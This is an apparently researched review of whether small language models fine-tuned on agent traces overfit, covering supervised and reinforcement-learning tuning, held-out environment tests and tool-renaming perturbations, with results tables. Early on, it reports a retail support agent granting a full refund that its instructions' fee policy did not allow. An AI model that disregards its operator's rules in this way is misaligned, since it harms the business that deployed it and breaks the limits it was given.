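# Do small language models overfit narrow agent traces, and can held-out end-to-end tests detect it?

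## Small models, recorded agent runs and the worry about overfitting

A language model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task in steps. At each step the model either gives its final answer or calls a tool, such as a search engine or a booking system, and reads the reply. Most agents send these steps to a large model in a data centre, which is expensive when the same kind of step comes up thousands of times a day. Developers can cut the cost by recording the large model at work and training a much smaller model to imitate the recordings.

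The small model then learns from a narrow sample: one set of tools, one range of requests and one large model's typical behavior. It may learn the task, but it may also overfit by learning features that help on that sample and are useless or harmful elsewhere.

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) define a small language model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers quickly enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025, that included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

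### One run and its trace

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026), a benchmark for agents whose tools change, gives a task that shows how a run works. A user who wants to travel from Beijing to Shanghai next Wednesday asks the agent to check morning high-speed trains and add them to a travel plan in a file. The agent's tools include one for today's date, one for station codes, one for tickets and one for adding items to a list.

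The model starts with the request and a description of each tool. It can sensibly call the date tool first, since "next Wednesday" depends on today's date. Software outside the model runs the call and adds the reply to the text the model reads at the next step. The model can then look up the station codes, search for tickets, write the result into the plan and tell the user what it found. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches the step limit.

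A trace records an agent's run: the request, any written reasoning, the tool calls, the replies and the answer. Traces contain mistakes as well as good work. In *Learning agent skills from production traces*, Komma, Kim and colleagues describe a customer who asked a retail support agent to cancel a $33 order four hours after placing it. The agent promised a full refund, although the policy in its instructions set a $5 fee after two hours. The system logged no error, and the response time was normal. A small model trained on this trace would learn to waive the fee.

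### How the small model learns from traces

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example data. It lowers a quantity called the loss:

L = −E[log p(action | history)]

The history is the request followed by each earlier action and the reply to it. The action is what the large model wrote next, whether reasoning, a tool call or the final answer. The term p(action | history) is the probability that the small model gives to that exact text, given the history. The logarithm makes the loss large when this probability is low. With natural logarithms, an action with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. E stands for the average over the training examples, and the minus sign makes the loss fall as the recorded actions become more probable. An action consists of many tokens, or word pieces, so its log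 probability is a sum with one term per token.

The tools do not run during this training. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a technical report on a family of research agents, the tools' recorded replies serve as part of the history. According to *ACC* (2026), a paper on training with long contexts, standard practice leaves those replies out of the loss, so the small model is trained to produce only the reasoning and the actions.

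As a result, the small model's training never includes the consequences of its own mistakes, because the large model produced every history. In use, a single wrong call can lead to a history unlike any in the training data. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* that an unexpected reply then becomes part of the input to every later decision, so errors compound along the run.

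The loss also doesn't reflect why the model takes an action. Suppose that every trace in the train-booking data calls a tool named "get-tickets". The small model can make that call more probable by learning to choose tools from their descriptions, or by memorising the name. Both lower the loss, and the difference appears only when the name changes.

Ordinary checks for overfitting can miss memorised tool names. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes the usual sign of overfitting as a loss that keeps falling on the training data while it rises on validation data, the examples kept aside for checking. But if the validation examples come from the same system as the training data, they contain the same tool names, so memorising those names lowers the loss on both.

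### The proposal to hand agent work to small specialists

Belcak and his colleagues at NVIDIA wrote the best-known argument for moving agents to small models. They also outline a conversion procedure in six steps:

1. Log the agent's model calls, apart from those that talk directly with a person. The log holds prompts, outputs and the contents of tool calls.
2. Clean the data by removing personal and other sensitive information. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough to fine-tune a small model.
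3. Cluster the prompts and actions to find recurring tasks, such as extracting data from a document or recognising what a user wants.
4. Choose one or more candidate models for each task, going by their abilities, benchmark results, licence and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each candidate on the examples for its task.
6. Repeat, retraining from time to time on new data as usage changes.

None of these steps explicitly includes a held-out test of the tuned model before it takes over. The procedure uses benchmarks to choose a candidate model, before tuning. It only outlines one possible route, so the omission should not be read as a claim that testing is unnecessary, but it does not specify what a developer should test.

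Later recipes partly fill the gap. NVIDIA's *Build Efficient AI Agents Through Model Distillation* presents software that automates much the same loop and evaluates the new model before a developer promotes it. Its sample configuration sets aside 20 evaluation examples from the same logs as the training data and treats the large model's responses as correct. In a demonstration on synthetic customer-service queries, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 98% of the tool-calling accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter original. That figure measures how well the copy matches the original on familiar traffic, and little else. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, recommend a further stage in which the candidate model processes a copy of some live traffic but cannot change any records. This is closer to real use, though it still covers only the tools and requests present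 at the time of the test.

### The argument for specialisation

The case for small specialist models is that agents use little of what a large model can do. Belcak and colleagues call an agent a "heavily instructed and externally choreographed gateway to a language model". Long prompts and careful control of the context restrict a large model to a small part of its abilities, so a small model fine-tuned for that part should be good enough.

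In their view, narrowness can even help. Other code has to read the model's output, and a given application normally uses one format for tool calls. The ability to produce other formats has no value there, and occasionally using one by mistake can break the program.

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026), a first-hand account, supports the point about format. Wang trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 11,621 recorded decisions from a live home-care scheduling agent. Before tuning, the model failed to produce a usable tool call in 23% of cases; afterwards it always produced one. The tuned model agreed with 91.3% of the recorded decisions in a validation set from separate batches, although it was not yet serving live traffic. However, the task is unusually favorable to the argument because each decision is a single call that adds one caregiver to a shift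 or rejects them, so there are no later steps for an early mistake to affect.

Belcak and colleagues dispute the most common objection, that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation and will therefore do better on any task, however narrow. They argue that the scaling studies behind this view hold the model's design fixed, but small and large models work best with different designs. The studies also leave out fine-tuning, and a small model can do more reasoning per answer on the same compute budget. They add that agents break complex problems into sub-tasks so simple that broad understanding helps little.

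The last reply matters most for overfitting, but it holds only while the sub-tasks in deployment resemble those in the logs. In its case studies, the paper estimates that specialized small models could reliably handle about 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, a software-writing agent, 40% in the workflow agent Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, which operates graphical programs. But it expects small models to struggle in Cradle when the interface changes or an error takes an unfamiliar form, and those are the situations where a model trained on old recordings would be weakest.

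### What changes after deployment

Tools change often. Liu and colleagues traced the release history of 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that connects language models to outside software. Between the first and latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The changes can be small. In the altered version of the train-booking task, the ticket tool gains a minimum-price setting and a fuller description of the departure station, while the other tools listed are unchanged. These servers are public, and a company that controls its own tools may change them more slowly, or at least know about changes in advance.

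The rules of a task also change. An early version of Wang's agent approved only 2 of 49 caregivers because it treated soft preferences as vetoes, and a one-line edit to the large model's prompt raised the number to 40. Wang estimates that fine-tuning again for each such change takes days or weeks, and therefore recommends tuning only after the desired behaviour has settled.

Small models take little compute to retrain, as Belcak and colleagues would point out, but the new traces can arrive only after the change, and retraining can itself do harm. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) tested retraining on synthetic deployment logs with increasing amounts of noise, and naive retraining lowered results by up to 43 points. The paper's own system accepts a new model only if it fails on no more than two examples that the old one answered correctly.

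A drop in score after the tools change doesn't prove overfitting, because the change makes some tasks harder. On the altered servers, task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and by 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are large general models rather than small specialists tuned on the old versions. Experiments have also measured failures in trace-tuned agents, but attributing those failures to the traces requires knowing how the untuned model performs after the same change.

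### Three meanings of "loss of generalisation"

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, define generalisability as consistently high performance across instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially those absent from the fine-tuning data. They also complain that researchers claim generalisability at very different scales, some for agents that move objects around in several kinds of room and others for agents that do web tasks from shopping to travel. In tuned agents, at least three different failures are described as poor generalisability.

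One is failure on a changed version of the same task. For example, an agent that could book train tickets may fail when the ticket tool is renamed or the user phrases the request casually, even though the correct solution is still available.

Another is failure to transfer to new tasks, as when someone asks the train-booking agent to file an expense claim. The agent may be no worse at this than before tuning; the training just did not help. New tasks are not always clearly distinct from changed versions of a familiar task. Zhang and colleagues imagine an agent that learned to book flights on Delta's website and must now use Frontier's, where the traveller's goal is the same but the prices, seat selection and payment work differently.

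Forgetting is the loss of an ability that the untuned model had. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports an extreme case in Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specialised in formal mathematical proofs. The model remained strong at proofs, but its accuracy on a general test of tool calling was nearly zero, down from 89.4% for its base model. Training on 100 traces from the proof domain restored much of the ability, so at least part of it had survived the specialisation.

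These failures can occur separately. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, and examined similar questions separately. The gains carried over well to tasks of a different difficulty in the same environment but only weakly to unseen environments, a difference that a single overall figure for generalisation would have hidden. Training on several environments in turn caused little forgetting.

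All three matter for a general model because users routinely give it tasks that nobody listed in advance, and they may need any ability it has lost.

For a specialist, the main danger is failure on changed versions of its own task, because its tools and users will change while its job stays the same. Failure to transfer to new tasks matters little if the surrounding software sends other work elsewhere. Forgetting general abilities matters more, because the specialist's own task may depend on them. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points in its experiments. It adds that the damage is worse when one request needs both a tuned skill and a general one, since losing either can spoil the whole answer. For example, a train-booking agent may call the ticket tool perfectly and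 still book the wrong train because it has become worse at following an instruction such as "only if it arrives before noon".

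## How trace-tuned agents perform in unfamiliar environments

Experiments on trace-tuned agents usually report two scores, one held-in and one held-out. A held-in test uses new tasks from an environment (a set of tools, rules and tasks) that supplied training traces. A held-out test uses tasks involving something the developers deliberately kept out of training, which in most of the experiments below is a whole environment. The untuned model's score on the same tasks matters as much as either, because it shows whether tuning destroyed an ability or the model never had it.

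### Early gains from a mixture of data

In *AgentTuning* (2023), Zeng, Liu and colleagues made an early attempt to train one model on traces from several kinds of agent task. They collected 1,866 traces from six environments, including a household simulator, a shopping website and a database, mostly with GPT-4 as the agent. In five of the six, they kept only runs that earned full marks. They then tuned the chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). They gave the traces a weight of 20% in training and gave the other 80% to ordinary conversations that people had held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

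The tuned models improved on both held-in and held-out tasks. Zeng and colleagues scaled the scores on each task so that the models they tested averaged 1. On that scale, the 7B model rose from 0.19 to 1.96 in the six training environments and from 0.38 to 0.67 in six held-out ones. The held-out gain was uneven across tasks. Success on simple browser tasks rose from 0% to 28.9%, but the score for answering questions from Wikipedia barely changed, and the score on WebArena, a harder set of web tasks, fell from 1.23% to 0.74%.

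It would be natural to credit the traces for the held-out gain. But the paper also reports models trained on the traces alone and on the conversations alone, and their held-out scores point elsewhere:

| Training data | 7B | 13B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untuned chat model) | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Traces only | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Conversations only | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.40 |

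At 7B and 13B, training on conversations alone produced nearly all of the improvement, while training on traces alone left the models scoring far below their starting point. Only the 70B model improved with traces alone, which suggests that the effect depends on model size. These are before-and-after comparisons, since all the versions at a given size started from the same chat model.

The mixed models' scores on the held-out tasks are probably slightly inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used those tasks to choose the 20% weight, trying a range of ratios on the 7B model and keeping the one that scored best. The tuned model still beat the untuned Llama 2 in a later test on other tasks. In *ATLAS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran AgentTuning's 7B model in four environments absent from its training data, where it averaged 10.5 against Llama 2's 0.5. Both scores are poor, but the difference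 shows that the tuned model had not simply memorised the six environments it was trained on.

### From household chores to science experiments

*AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared a familiar environment with four unfamiliar ones. The familiar one was ALFWorld, a text simulation of a home. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and types commands to open a fridge, take an apple, heat it and put it somewhere. In SciWorld, one of the unfamiliar environments, the agent also moves between rooms and handles objects. However, the rooms belong to a laboratory, the agent can take more kinds of action, and many tasks are experiments with several stages and specialised equipment.

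The other three were BabyAI, where the agent moves around a grid and fetches objects; PDDL, a set of strategy games; and Jericho, a collection of text adventures. Fu and colleagues recorded a success rate, the share of tasks the agent finished, and a progress rate, which also counts intermediate goals. They allowed 30 steps per task.

They tuned Llama 3 on two existing collections of traces. Agent-FLAN, a 2024 successor to the AgentTuning data, has 34,440 examples, of which 672 come from ALFWorld and none from the other four environments. AgentGym has 14,485 examples, and its environments include ALFWorld, BabyAI and SciWorld. Their own collection, AgentRefine, has no traces from any of the five. These are the success rates in per cent, with an asterisk where the training data included that environment:

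| Model | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SciWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.4 | 45.5 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 8B, Agent-FLAN data | 67.2* | 25.0 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| 8B, AgentGym data | 61.9* | 47.3* | 18.9* | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 8B, AgentRefine data | 44.8 | 37.5 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 67.2 | 48.2 | 42.2 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| 70B, Agent-FLAN data | 80.5* | 32.1 | 5.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
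| 70B, AgentRefine data | 67.2 | 44.6 | 17.7 | 38.3 | 15.0 |

The 8B model tuned on Agent-FLAN data scored three times as high as the Instruct model on ALFWorld but did worse than it in three of the four unfamiliar environments. Some of these gaps rest on few tasks. SciWorld has 90, so 1.1% is one success and 7.8% is seven. The progress rate gives a firmer comparison, and it was also much lower for the tuned model, at 10.9% against 41.1% for the Instruct model. At 70B, the gap in successes is large too, with the tuned model solving 5 tasks and the Instruct model 38. The pattern also appeared in Mistral 7B, from another developer, which reached 77.6% on ALFWorld with Agent-FLAN data but solved no SciWorld tasks.

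In one SciWorld run, the Agent-FLAN model looked for a fork in the kitchen, although the task description said it was in the bedroom. It tried to visit a drawer and a countertop, which exist in ALFWorld but not in SciWorld, and it used ALFWorld's form of the movement command. In a Jericho game, the same model tried to go to a cell, failed, asked for the list of valid actions, and then kept trying to go to the cell.

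### Whether tuning caused the low scores

In the table, the Instruct model succeeds on 7.8% of SciWorld tasks and the trace-tuned model on 1.1%, but the two had different starting points, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning on traces lowered success. Fu and colleagues used base versions of Llama 3 for most of their experiments. A base model has learned only to predict text. Meta made the Instruct version from it with much more training, including reinforcement learning, and Fu and colleagues credit that training for the Instruct model's strong results.

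They give no scores for the untuned base model. The Agent-FLAN model's poor SciWorld result could therefore mean that the traces destroyed an ability, or that the base model never had it and the traces failed to supply it. The AgentTuning results make the second explanation plausible, since ordinary conversations did the most to help small models in new environments. Fu and colleagues also found that adding such conversations raised held-out scores.

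In an appendix experiment, Fu and colleagues removed the 672 ALFWorld examples from Agent-FLAN and trained the 8B model again. Its ALFWorld score fell to 1.5%, as expected, but its SciWorld score rose only from 1.1% to 2.2%, or from one task to two. The ALFWorld traces can hardly be the main reason for the failure on SciWorld. They may have hurt performance on BabyAI, where removing them raised success from 25.0% to 32.1%.

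The 67.2% and 1.1% figures support the limited conclusion that the model's skill in ALFWorld came from ALFWorld's own traces and that very little of it carried over to a similar-looking environment.

### The same chores in different words

A change of environment alters many things at once. Fu and colleagues also made a much smaller change, to the wording of ALFWorld's actions. The instructions stated the new wording and the simulator accepted it, so every task kept its solution. The success rates at 8B, in per cent, were:

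| Wording of the actions | Agent-FLAN | AgentGym | AgentRefine | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 67.2 | 61.9 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| "Clean", "cool" and "heat" an object "using" an appliance, not "with" it | 21.6 | 29.1 | 50.0 | 23.1 |
| "Move to" a place, not "go to" it | 51.4 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 24.6 |
| "From" a place "take" an object, with the original order reversed | 27.6 | 32.8 | 54.5 | 17.9 |
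| No space between an item's name and its number | 52.2 | 38.8 | 45.5 | 17.9 |

The Agent-FLAN model lost more than two thirds of its successes when "with" was replaced by "using". The change barely affected the Instruct model, and a person who had learned to do these chores would barely notice it. The tuned model had evidently learned to produce particular strings of words, and kept producing them even when the instructions called for different wording.

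The paper lists a fifth "perturbation", under which Agent-FLAN scored 1.5%. This score comes from the model retrained without ALFWorld traces and tested on the original wording, so it measures the value of the traces rather than the effect of rewording. The paper's average fall of about 30 points for Agent-FLAN includes both this score and the original one. Averaging only the four real rewordings gives 38.2%, a fall of 29 points, so the mistake barely changes the reported fall.

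Without ALFWorld traces the model scored 1.5%, and with them it scored at least 21.6% under every wording. It must have learned a good deal that still applied after the changes, perhaps where objects tend to be or in what order to do things. Memorised phrases account for much of its advantage, but clearly not all of it. Four changes in one environment can't precisely separate the effect of memorised phrases from that of other learning. That would require controlled changes to tools and their replies.

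### Training on corrected mistakes

Fu and colleagues blame the looping behaviour on traces that contain only correct steps. A model trained on them has never seen what to do after an error. The AgentRefine data therefore includes errors on purpose, and GPT-4o wrote all of it:

1. GPT-4o receives a short description of a fictional person and invents an environment to suit, with places, objects, a task and a list of permitted actions. It adds some distracting places and objects to make mistakes likely.
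2. It then plays both sides of the game. As game master it describes what happens and flags errors, and as player it reasons and acts.
3. A program checks the format of the actions and whether the player completes the task. It sends the trace back if the player has made and corrected fewer than two mistakes.
4. The small model trains on the result, with the mistakes left out of the loss.

In the notation used earlier for the loss, the last step amounts to

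L = −E[Σ mₜ log p(actionₜ | historyₜ)]

The sum runs over the steps of a trace, and mₜ is 1 if the action at step t was right and 0 if it was a mistake. Mistakes still appear in the history of every later step, so the small model practises recovering from them without being trained to make them. Human annotators checked GPT-4's labels on 100 steps and agreed with 94% of the "right" labels and 82% of the "wrong" ones.

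Giving the mistaken actions zero weight in training matters a lot. In a smaller experiment with 8,000 traces, Fu and colleagues trained a model on the mistaken actions as well as the correct ones, and its success rate fell from 48.5% to 29.9% on ALFWorld and from 37.1% to 23.2% on BabyAI. When they instead generated traces without any mistakes or corrections, progress dropped from 33.1% to 21.3% on SciWorld and from 26.2% to 13.8% on Jericho, though ALFWorld results improved slightly. Practice at recovering from errors seems to help in unfamiliar environments.

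Training on corrected mistakes does not explain why AgentRefine's scores stayed steady under rewording. The model trained without them scored between 38.8% and 53.7% across the four rewordings, and the model trained with them scored between 40.2% and 56.7%. A simpler explanation is that AgentRefine's data contains no ALFWorld traces, so its models had no ALFWorld phrases to memorise. The amount of varied data also mattered. With 4,000 traces instead of 8,000, the score under one rewording fell to 13.4%.

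AgentRefine's approach may weaken its performance in the familiar environment, ALFWorld, but this is uncertain because the result depends on how the models choose words. In the main results, each model always picked its most probable next word, and AgentRefine scored 44.8% on ALFWorld against Agent-FLAN's 67.2%. When Fu and colleagues let the models choose with some randomness and averaged ten runs, the order reversed, with AgentRefine at 60.1% and Agent-FLAN at 54.7%. On SciWorld, the same method gave AgentRefine 10.4% and Agent-FLAN 1.2%.

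Fu and colleagues were also testing their own method. They trained their model for ten passes over the data and reported the checkpoint with the best average results, which tends to favour their model. AgentRefine also did not reliably beat the Instruct models. It trailed the 8B Instruct model on BabyAI, and at 70B it tied on ALFWorld and scored lower on every other benchmark, with 17.7% against 42.2% on SciWorld. A developer who already has a good Instruct model would learn more by testing that model before and after tuning it.

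### The same falls in a second paper

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical damage from rewording, with falls of 25.6 points for AgentGym and 30.3 for Agent-FLAN. Its success and progress rates for Agent-FLAN, AgentGym and AgentRefine match those of Fu and colleagues to the decimal under every condition, even though *AgentRM* describes the tuned models as starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Fu and colleagues used base models. Two separate sets of training runs would not agree so exactly, so the two papers count as one measurement rather than a replication.

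Xia and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one task at a time and tested each version on the others. Each version improved only on the task it was tuned on. Narrow tuning harmed performance on other tasks, as it did in the *AgentRefine* comparison, which did not start from the Instruct model.

Their remedy is to leave the agent untuned and train a second 8B model, a reward model, to score its work. They let an agent explore many branches of the same task in WebShop (a simulated online shop), ALFWorld and SciWorld, and estimated the value of each intermediate state from the outcomes of the runs that passed through it. They then trained the reward model to predict those values. The untuned agent attempts a task five times, and the reward model selects the attempt it scores highest.

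Across nine environments, the method raised the average score from 52.7 to 61.5. The reward model had not been trained on six of the nine. Scores rose in five of those six, with the largest gain in a maze game, from 52 to 80, but fell in PDDL, from 37.7 to 33.3. Rewording ALFWorld's actions made little difference, with success rates between 48.5% and 54.5%. Every task takes five attempts and a second model, which is a drawback for anyone who chose a small model to save money. The method also suits a simulator better than a booking system, where each attempt could buy a ticket.

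### Cases where tuning helped elsewhere

Other before-and-after comparisons are more favorable to trace tuning. Chen and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on complete traces from ten environments: a web shop, several games and simulations, and tools for weather, films and to-do lists. Its average held-in score rose from 27.7 to 60.5, and its average in four environments that had supplied no traces rose from 27.2 to 36.2.

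Nearly all of that nine-point gain comes from one environment, a tool for looking up academic papers, where the score rose from 40 to 75. The score on a spreadsheet tool rose by 5.5 points, while scores on the two unseen games, Jericho and PDDL, fell slightly. The training data had included three other tool-using environments, so the model improved most on an environment closely related to one it had trained on. An average over "unseen environments" can therefore depend heavily on which environments similar to the training ones the tester includes.

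Results are also mixed for newer small models. In *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), standard tuning on coding-agent traces made 4B models better at repairing software but lowered several of their scores on other benchmarks.

### Learning by trial and error in one environment

Imitation may not be the only cause of narrowness. An agent trained by reinforcement learning never copies a large model's traces, yet it may still see only one set of tools and rules. Xi and colleagues, whose work on task difficulty came up earlier, trained 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct in one environment and tested each in four others. Besides ALFWorld, BabyAI and WebShop, they used SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine, and TextCraft, where it makes items from the game Minecraft. The 7B scores were:

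| Test environment | Untuned | Trained in WebShop | Trained in SearchQA | Trained in TextCraft | Trained in ALFWorld | Trained in BabyAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop | 28.59 | 86.50 | 47.07 | 38.30 | 34.31 | 10.25 |
| SearchQA | 31.19 | 33.28 | 46.12 | 32.19 | 29.59 | 29.41 |
| TextCraft | 33.63 | 40.75 | 35.25 | 80.88 | 36.13 | 39.25 |
| ALFWorld | 26.56 | 24.13 | 16.75 | 31.50 | 92.00 | 28.13 |
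| BabyAI | 67.00 | 79.21 | 80.33 | 77.95 | 72.91 | 88.79 |

Training in an environment raised the score there by 15 to 65 points. Scores in the other environments rose by only 3.4 points on average, but they rose in 15 of the 20 cases. The 3B model improved in 13 of 20 cases.

The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, a gain of 18 points. In the paper's example run, the untuned model pasted the shopper's entire request into the search bar and got a page of irrelevant products. After training on SearchQA, the agent searched for the important details and picked them out of the results. This suggests that the gain came from a search skill that helps with both answering questions in SearchQA and buying products in WebShop.

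The worst case was the 7B model trained on BabyAI, which fell from 28.59 to 10.25 on WebShop. Xi and colleagues point out that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and they think the agent came to depend on the list and did poorly in environments without one. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain the results, because the 3B model went through the same training and improved on WebShop, from 15.30 to 28.36. It got worse on ALFWorld instead, from 13.19 to 4.50.

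The damage was also reversible. When Xi and colleagues trained the BabyAI agent further on WebShop, it scored 83.60 there, close to the 86.50 of an agent trained only on WebShop. But an agent trained first on TextCraft and then on BabyAI dropped from 38.30 to 23.00 on WebShop, which it had never been trained on. A developer would notice that loss only by testing on WebShop.

Liu, Guan and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Meta and got much worse results (*Paying Less Generalization Tax*, 2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning in ALFWorld, WebShop, SciWorld or Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Sixteen of the 18 held-out scores fell. For example, training in WebShop cut ALFWorld success from 25.8% to 10.8%. They repeated each experiment three times, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

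The two studies used different model families and partly different environments, and neither isolates the reason their results disagree. One possible reason is that newly learned skills are easier to lose. The Llama model could do almost nothing in WebShop at first, so the Meta team gave it 20 steps of training there before the main experiment, which brought its starting score to 34.4%.

In the Meta experiments, some models had supervised fine-tuning on traces from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld before reinforcement learning. This helped preserve their performance in those environments. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, WebShop success fell by 11% of its starting value, compared with 56% for a model without the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on Sokoban, which the traces did not cover. After reinforcement learning in either ALFWorld or WebShop, the fine-tuned models'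 Sokoban scores fell from 14.1% to below 10%, while scores rose slightly in models without the fine-tuning.

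## What a tuned model memorises about its tools

Lv and colleagues built an artificial environment that allows finer comparisons than rewording ALFWorld's actions did. They could change a tool's name, description or reply, or the order in which the tools depend on each other, while keeping everything else the same. Most of their tests are perturbation tests, which change one feature of a familiar task but leave it solvable.

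In this environment, a model answers questions about places in Beijing using twelve tools that look up names, phone numbers, coordinates, districts, categories and ticket prices, or calculate distances. The researchers replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings and used different places for training and testing, so a model can't answer from memory. There are 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks, and each takes one to six tool calls.

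One task asks for the location of the place with phone number 00001433. No tool turns a phone number directly into a location, so the model first calls "caller_id_lookup", which returns the place's name. It passes the name to "search_map_coordinates", receives a longitude and latitude, and gives them as the answer. The main tools form a one-way circle from phone number to name, name to coordinates, and coordinates to phone number.

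Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning for 800 steps on worked solutions. A program generated the chains of calls, and a language model turned them into natural questions and answers. The other was reinforcement learning for 280 steps, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the right format. On the ordinary test tasks, the untuned model scored 29.3%, the supervised model 82.3% and the reinforcement-learning model 91.4%.

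The appendix has enough detail to compare all three models under each change. Many of the tests alter one tool at a time, and the table below shows the results for the tool that looks up adult ticket prices. Scores are percentages of all 880 tasks. Many of those tasks never need that tool, so the drops in score understate the failure rate on the tasks that do.

| Test | Untuned | Supervised, 800 steps | Reinforcement learning, 280 steps |
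| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original tools and questions | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Price tool has a new name with the same meaning | 30.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| Price tool has a meaningless code as its name | 21.6 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Price tool now forbidden for this use, replacement listed | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Price tool fails and names its replacement | 23.2 | 48.9 | 88.5 |
| Price tool fails with a plain error message | 20.7 | 45.7 | 54.3 |
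| Price tool returns nothing | 18.1 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Question padded with irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Dependencies between tools reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Same structure, but in a medical setting | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Both tuned models beat the untuned one in every row, so a developer looking only at these totals would be right to prefer either of them. But some of the drops come from behaviours that the untuned model showed much less or not at all.

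### Following the name instead of the description

A model that has learned what a tool does should work with it under any name, provided the description is accurate. The supervised model mostly did so when the new name had the same meaning, losing 4 points when "get_adult_cost_by_name" became "fetch_grownup_price_using_name".

Oddly, a smaller change, to "get_1_adult_cost_by_name", lowered the score more, to 66.9%. The model may start writing the familiar name and complete it as it did in training, although adding "for" to the name of the coordinates tool had almost no effect.

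In the test with meaningless codes, a model has only the tool's description to go on. The supervised model lost 15 points on the price tool, but the untuned model also did worse, from a much lower starting score. Averaged over the three tools that Lv and colleagues renamed, the supervised model lost 21% of its ordinary score, the untuned model 24%, and the reinforcement-learning model only 6%. The supervised model's drop therefore doesn't show that tuning made it more dependent on names, since a meaningful name is useful information and any model may do worse without it.

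*ALIAS* (2026), a study of models that write formal software specifications, found the same problem with renaming tests. Renaming lowered a Qwen model's success by 4.9 points on tasks it had never seen and so could not have memorised.

Better evidence comes from a test in which a tool's name and description conflict. The familiar price tool stays in the list, but its description now says that it calculates only service fees and must not be used for its old purpose. A second tool, with an unfamiliar name, does what the price tool used to do. In one failed run from a similar test, the coordinates tool was described as a connection check that returned a fixed position for the Eiffel Tower. The agent called it anyway, with the name of the place it was looking for, and gave the result as its answer.

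Here tuning clearly changed which tools the model called. Calls to the forbidden price tool made up 1.6% of the untuned model's tool calls and 23.4% of the supervised model's. The share rose from 7.9% to 22.0% for the distance tool and from 1.7% to 7.6% for the coordinates tool. After reinforcement learning, the three shares were 4.8%, 6.4% and 0.1%, about the same on average as in the untuned model.

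Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) had reported similar evidence in *Hammer*, an earlier study of small models. When they tested xLAM-1B, a model tuned for function calling, they replaced function and parameter names with random strings. Its performance dropped sharply, even though the descriptions still contained everything it needed. Their own models, trained with random names in place of the real ones, had a much smaller drop. They also warn that a model that has learned to give the parameter "timeout" as a whole number of seconds may keep doing so when a new tool requires text such as "10s".

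But models relied on tool names to some extent even before any tuning on tools. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on single requests with altered tools. One group of tests changed tools' names and their stated costs or response times, for example by adding a suffix such as "Fast" or "Budget" to a wrong tool's name. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested efficiency even when its description listed a higher cost. Accuracy fell by 44.6 points for the untuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 44.3 points for a supervised version and 45.0 points for one trained by reinforcement learning, so neither kind of training had much effect on this weakness in these tests.

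### Acting as if every call had worked

In the supervised training data, every tool reply shows that the preceding call was correct. A model can therefore reproduce the next recorded action without checking whether the last one succeeded. Lv and colleagues tested this with tools that fail and return instructions for what to do next. In the simplest version, the price tool returns a message that it is unavailable, with the name of another tool to use.

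They also scored, from 0 to 1, how actively each model tried another route after a failure. When the failed tool's output named a replacement, the untuned model scored 0.99 for the distance tool, 1.00 for coordinates and 0.72 for prices, even though it got most tasks wrong. The supervised model scored 0.12, 0.32 and 0.19, and the reinforcement-learning model scored at least 0.99 on all three. This is the study's best evidence that supervised tuning destroyed a useful ability.

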